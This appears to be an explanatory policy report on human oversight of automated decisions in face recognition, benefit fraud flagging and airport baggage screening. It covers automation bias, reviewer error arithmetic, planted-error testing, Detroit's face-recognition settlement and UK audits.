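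Accountability has produced mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, and it does not show that feeling accountable made pilots check more.

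Kupfer and colleagues got a similar result when they told a third group of their recruiters that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. These recruiters felt more responsible, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from 52 students who used an automated aid to identify targets in simulated combat. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. An agency can easily tell its reviewers that they are responsible, but it should not assume that they will then catch more errors.

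### Why two reviewers may amount to one

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses a share m of the wrong outputs, the share that gets past both is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the reviewers' misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 45% of wrong outputs, about the average in Hua and colleagues' experiment on trust.

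| | Wrong outputs that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 45% |
| Two independent reviewers (r = 0) | 20% |
| Two reviewers with related misses (r = 0.6) | 35% |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors (r = 1) | 45% |

Showing both reviewers the same wrong score pushes them towards the same mistake and raises r. Howard and colleagues' experiment with labels suggests that telling the second reviewer what the first decided has the same effect. A blind second review, where the reviewer sees neither the score nor the first verdict, removes both influences. The reviewers are still not fully independent, because the same close lookalike can fool both of them.

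The second review takes time and can also cause more true matches to be rejected. In the same experiment by Hua and colleagues, people overruled about 7% of the system's correct verdicts. If two independent reviewers each did that and either could veto a match, they would reject about 14% of the true matches.

### A procedure for a face search

Suppose police search a database with a still from a burglary, and the software returns eight candidates. It gives one of them a score of 93, and that man has a conviction for burglary. The following procedure would hide the score and the conviction from the reviewers until they have compared the faces.

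| Step | Tested or only proposed? |
|---|---|
| 1. Hide the scores, ranking and biographical details, and shuffle the faces | Partly tested: experiments show that such details can influence people, but not how much hiding them would help |
| 2. Record a judgement and a reason for each candidate | Answering first tested on other tasks; judging every face on a list only proposed |
| 3. Get a blind second opinion on the whole list | Only proposed, though tests of labels on face pairs support keeping it blind |
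| 4. Reveal the scores once both reviewers have answered | Only proposed for face lists |
| 5. Require evidence unrelated to appearance before an arrest | Only proposed; Detroit and Indiana have similar rules |

None of the experiments above tested the whole procedure, and apart from the pilots, nearly all the participants were students or online workers. A police force should therefore try the procedure on searches with known answers before relying on it.

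An accurate system's output helps people match faces, and hiding the scores removes that help. Revealing them at step 4 restores it while still giving the force two judgements that the software has not influenced. If a reviewer then changes an answer, the record should keep both versions.

At step 2, the reviewer marks each face "same", "different" or "cannot tell", and must be free to reject all eight. The reviewer should write down the reasons immediately, because Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there. Lumbroso proposes also recording what would have changed the decision, in a form that someone else can test. For a face, the reviewer might write "I would have rejected him if a sharper image showed no scar on the left eyebrow", which a colleague who finds a sharper image can then check.

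At step 3, the second reviewer needs all eight faces in a new order, because sending only the face the first reviewer chose would reveal the choice. The force should also send some lists from which the first reviewer chose nobody, or the second reviewer will soon learn that every list contains a colleague's suspect. If the two disagree, a trained facial examiner could compare the faces without knowing which reviewer made which choice.

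At three minutes a face, one reviewer needs 24 minutes to check a list of eight candidates, and two reviewers need 48 minutes between them. Roughly 216,000 UK searches a year return a possible match. If each produced eight candidates, the two reviews would take about 173,000 hours in total, a year's work for more than 100 people. A force could reduce this by using the full procedure only when a match might lead to an arrest.

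Step 5 protects people even if both reviewers are wrong. Police would need evidence such as stolen goods or a phone's location before they could arrest the man with the burglary conviction. A line-up would not count, so on Robert Dillon's account this rule would have prevented his arrest. It would also delay or prevent some arrests of guilty people when the only evidence is camera footage.

### Regular work without the software

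Reviewers could also spend some time comparing faces without the software's output, using pairs for which a trainer knows the answer. This would keep them in practice at the part of the task they still do, and give the force a record of how accurate they are alone. In a benefit office, officers could assess some claims from the file before the program scores them.

Such sessions are only a proposal, and practice alone may not be enough, since it did not seem to help the passport officers in White and colleagues' study. Telling reviewers the right answer after each pair might help them learn more from the same work. The sessions would take little time, since an hour a month for 20 reviewers is 240 hours a year. It is unclear from the colonoscopy studies whether unaided skill fades, so an agency cannot use them to decide how often to hold the sessions.

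## What can an agency do beyond the individual reviewer?

Before an agency relies on its reviewers, it can test whether they catch errors, and it can keep testing them afterwards. It can also restrict what staff may do with a system's output and give the people affected a way to object. A reviewer working alone cannot correct bad data, an unlawful rule or a queue that is far too long.

### Proof before adoption

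Green would replace blanket requirements for human review with a two-stage procedure. The agency would first write a report that justifies using the algorithm and gives evidence that its form of human oversight works. Without such evidence, Green would have everyone assume that the oversight will fail. The agency would then publish the report, and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it.

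The report must first explain why the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses. For the rest, whether the algorithm belongs depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data. Decisions with higher stakes need stronger evidence.

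| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Where the table says "mainly" people, the agency may use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves those people's decisions. Green wants agencies to begin with cheap laboratory experiments on lay people, which can expose problems early, and then test the staff who will do the work. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups. None of the policies in Green's survey required testing people and an algorithm together before adoption.

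A convincing test would use cases with known answers and measure how well staff do alone, how well the algorithm does alone, and how well staff do with its output. Leaving out any of these results can mislead. In Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments, people did better with an accurate system's help than without it, but worse than the system alone. An agency that left out the system's own result could present its reviewers as a success. Agencies should also publish the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs they reject, and set a pass mark for both before seeing the results.

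The test also has to match the procedure that staff will follow. In its Child Benefit pilot, HMRC used experienced staff and checked payroll records before stopping payments, but it did neither in the full launch. Approval would do little good if an agency could make changes like these without seeking approval again.

Green's example of the public stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. National agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, as US agencies already do with new regulations. Green admits that involving the public properly is still an open challenge. A council can also approve a bad system. A small police force may be unable to afford experiments. Forces that buy the same product could share the cost, although each would still need to test its own staff.

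### Planted errors at the airport

Reviewers may be more careful in an experiment than during routine work, so an agency also needs to test them on the job. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Security screeners press a button when they see something suspicious and immediately learn whether it was an added image.

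Airports can test screeners by inserting images of threats into X-rays of real bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of the images. The images also make it easier to do the job well, because screeners see threats more often. People are worse at finding rare things, including mismatched faces, and real bombs are extremely rare.

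Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with results from covert tests, which are closer to a real threat because people try to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. The data covered nearly 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport, along with 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who did better on the planted images were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the planted images. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing screeners, or one year with another, than for estimating how many weapons get through.

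### How many tests are enough?

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%. The usual margin of error for a share p of n cases is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points, so their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A single reviewer who catches 6 out of 10 errors could have a true rate from about 30% to 85%.

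An office can therefore judge its whole procedure long before it can fairly judge one officer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener allowed a rough comparison between screeners, if the images were hard enough. Before requiring anyone to retrain, they recommend getting a more reliable score, which took an average of 214 images. Waiting for errors to occur naturally would take far longer. At ten false alerts a year, the Metropolitan Police would need a decade to collect 100.

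A benefit office could test its reviewers by adding invented claimants to the flagged cases, some flagged wrongly and some rightly. With 100 of each and 15 minutes per file, the test would take 50 hours of staff time. The test needs rightly flagged claimants because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues had no usable count of false alarms, so their study cannot show how many harmless bags the best screeners stopped. The office would also have to remove the invented files before it sends letters or tells another agency about them.

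The result depends heavily on which errors the office plants. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of simple slips and 31% of errors that required knowing the reporting rules. At those rates, they would catch about 72% of the errors in a test with 80 slips and 20 rule errors, but about 41% if the numbers were reversed. An office could therefore raise its score by planting easier errors. Planted errors modeled on past mistakes found through complaints or audits make a better test, though they leave out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

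### Staff who recognise the tests

Screeners have reported that they sometimes detect a planted image because it looks artificial. For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. To measure this effect, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger showed 83 professional screeners a selection of 600 planted images from an airport, mixed with harmless ones (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025).

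Planted objects were easier to detect when they appeared at odd angles, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. About one image in six had an odd angle. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without those clues, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted images instead of 11.7%, which is a small distortion. The study did not test a more serious possibility, that screeners learn to search for odd-looking images and overlook real weapons.

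At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, average scores rose over four years, either because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe after learning that it contains no planted image, which is one reason they want airports to keep running covert tests.

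Reviewers could spot an invented benefit claim by its missing history or unusually tidy file. The agency could make test claims more convincing by copying old cases and changing the identifying details. Staff would also have less reason to look for the tests if their individual results did not affect pay or promotion.

### Detroit's limits on arrests and line-ups

Planted tests measure how often review fails, while Detroit's rules on police use of face recognition aim to keep a failure from leading to an arrest. The city adopted them in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had arrested at home, in front of his wife and two children, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The ACLU, a civil liberties group whose lawyers represented Williams, reports in *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* that he was one of three people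 known to have been wrongfully arrested after Detroit police relied on face recognition, all of them black. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets out the terms.

- **Line-ups:** Police need independent and reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold a line-up based on a face search. They may not show the witness the photograph that the search found, or mention the search. The witness sees one photograph at a time and states how confident they are.
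- **Warrants:** A face search and a line-up are never enough together. The detective must record what other evidence establishes probable cause, and two supervisors must approve it.
- **Records:** Staff record the quality of the probe image. They also record how many other photographs of the same person were in the database without appearing as possible matches. If anyone is charged, the prosecutor receives these forms.
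- **Past cases:** The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors about those with no other evidence than a search or a search and a line-up.

Requiring a count of the other photographs of the same person is clever. If a database holds six pictures of a man and the software picked out only one, the match may be due more to that picture's lighting or angle than to his face.

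The demand for other evidence is probably a stronger protection than the supervisors' approval, because a detective who has to write down independent evidence must first find some. Two supervisors who read the same file can both miss what the detective left out, as the judge in Robert Dillon's case may have done.

It is hard to judge the rules by counting wrongful arrests. If the three known cases happened over seven years, there would be about a 42% chance of seeing no new case in the next two years even if the rules had no effect. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the police chief had already announced new policies in August 2023, after another wrongful arrest claim, so any improvement might not be due to the settlement alone. A better measure would be how many face matches detectives abandoned because they found no other evidence, and how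 many of those people turned out to be innocent. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so anyone collecting these figures under its supervision has until about mid-2028.

### What outside auditors examine

A regulator can find problems that no officer would notice from individual matches. One officer sees too few alerts to tell whether the software makes more errors with one ethnic group. Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The pause came before the ICO's audit of the force. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says it had warned almost a year earlier that Essex had not checked its algorithm's accuracy. The group also says 2.5 million people had their faces scanned in the meantime.

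In 2025 and 2026, the ICO audited five police forces in England and Wales, including South Wales, Gwent, Essex and Leicestershire, for compliance with data protection law. In Leicestershire, which did not use live face recognition, the auditors looked at retrospective searches and found a reasonable level of assurance, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The auditors made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists the areas that need improvement, including senior oversight, staff training, records of where images come from, how long forces keep images, and checks for accuracy and bias.

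The number of recommendations is a poor measure of how well officers review matches. A force can keep perfect records and train everyone without knowing what share of false matches its staff catch. Outsiders also have difficulty following up on the recommendations. Computer Weekly found that the published summary of the South Wales and Gwent audit gave each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective use, but left out the recommendations themselves. The police said that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and had produced no false alerts for several years. That is a good record for the software, but it also means that officers there have had no recent errors to catch, so only a test with planted false matches could show whether they would catch one.

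Auditors can visit only a limited number of forces. Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026) reports that William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said closely scrutinising all 43 territorial forces every year was "an impossible task" for his small team. If mergers left fewer than 20 forces, he could visit each one every two years. Webster also said that some forces buy biometric technology without fully understanding it. An audit after the purchase is too late to settle whether the force should buy the technology, which Green wants decided first.

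### Registers, caseloads, reasons and appeals

A public register of algorithms at least lets people find out that a system exists. Canada's federal register describes what each system is meant to do, but a claimant or journalist also needs to know how well its reviewers perform. Each entry could give the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, the number of tests behind that figure and the date. Agencies concerned that openness helps people cheat could fairly withhold the exact rule that triggers a fraud flag, but publishing the reviewers' results would give a fraudster little help.

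The EU also limits the workload of airport screeners, who may inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes, however, that little is known about how performance changes over a session. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, though the initial drop was only 2%.

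A benefit office needs to limit the number of files its officers review more than the minutes they spend reviewing. If two officers can properly check 56 files a day between them, reviewing 400 flags in a day would take about 15 officers. A limit of 56 protects people only if the other 344 flags have no effect until someone has read the file. Some of those claimants will therefore keep receiving money they are not entitled to. The office could also send fewer flags for review, but it should then check a sample of the cases it leaves out.

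Requiring reasons for only one choice can work against good review. Home Office staff using its immigration tool had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Asking for a sentence in both cases would remove that difference. The sentence should name the evidence, such as "payslips for March and April show no earnings", because a reviewer can type "agree with system" without looking at any. Detroit's warrant rule sets a similar requirement for detectives who want to act on a facial recognition match.

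Appeals catch some of what reviewers miss, if people know they can appeal. In a useful notice, the office would tell the claimant that a program flagged them, explain what the program found and give them time to reply before stopping any money. Someone who did not approve the original flag should hear the appeal. The office should also look for patterns in the appeals it loses. If ten appeals about ferry journeys succeed, the travel data are probably missing ferry journeys, and other affected families have probably not appealed. Appeals help much less when a person's risk score is wrongly low, because that person may not know they have missed out on protection.

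### Better review, full automation or a ban?

Paying for better review makes most sense when staff can find evidence that the system lacks, as Allegheny County's call screeners could. In research for the ICO, 81% of respondents agreed that police officers should review face matches manually, but this support does not show that such reviews work.

The main objection to better checks is their cost, as agencies often buy these systems to save money. But HMRC expected its Child Benefit project to return about £14 for every £1 spent. If better checks had doubled the cost without reducing the savings, the return would still have been £7. If a saving disappears once somebody reads the files, it was probably never worth much. However, spending more does not guarantee a good catch rate, and an agency could spend years improving a review that never becomes good enough.

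Full automation is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Suppose a system flags 10,000 people and 95% of the flags are right. Suppose also that reviewers catch 55% of the wrong flags and reject 7% of the right ones, which are roughly the rates in Hua and colleagues' experiment on trust.

| | With reviewers | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly penalised | 225 | 500 |
| Correct flags rejected | 665 | 0 |
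| Total mistakes | 890 | 500 |

The reviewers save 275 people from a wrongful penalty but dismiss 665 correct flags, which adds 390 mistakes. They are worth having if wrongly penalising one person is at least 2.4 times as bad as dismissing one correct flag. A wrongful arrest or the wrongful loss of a family's income surely meets that threshold, but a wrongful parking fine may not, and there the agency could spend the reviewers' salaries on quick appeals instead. Without reviewers to blame for a bad system, responsibility also stays with the managers who chose it.

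A fault in an automated system can spread to thousands of cases before anyone notices, as happened with Michigan's MiDAS. An agency can reduce the risk to people by automating only decisions in their favour. When HMRC used payroll records to restore families' payments automatically, a mistake would have cost some public money but left no eligible family without income.

Supporters of a ban argue that some harms would remain even if every output were correct. Green's examples are face recognition and predictive policing, which critics consider unjust however accurate they become. On this view, better review could do harm by making such systems harder to oppose. Metro Times reports that the ACLU still supports a ban on face recognition despite the Detroit settlement. Another argument for bans is that nobody can properly check some uses. If an official sees a high risk score with no reason for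 it, as Amnesty says happened in the Dutch tax authority, they cannot tell whether it is right, however much time or training they have.

A ban removes the system's benefits along with its errors. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, says the technology is removing thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders from London's streets. The court found the force's policy lawful. Some of those offenders would have escaped arrest without the cameras, though nobody knows how many. A ban also returns decisions to people, who also misidentify strangers and misjudge claimants.

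Legislators can ban a particular use of an automated system, as Detroit's settlement does with arrests based only on a face search and a line-up. Some guilty people will escape arrest, but an innocent person who looks like the culprit won't have to rely on an officer noticing the difference.
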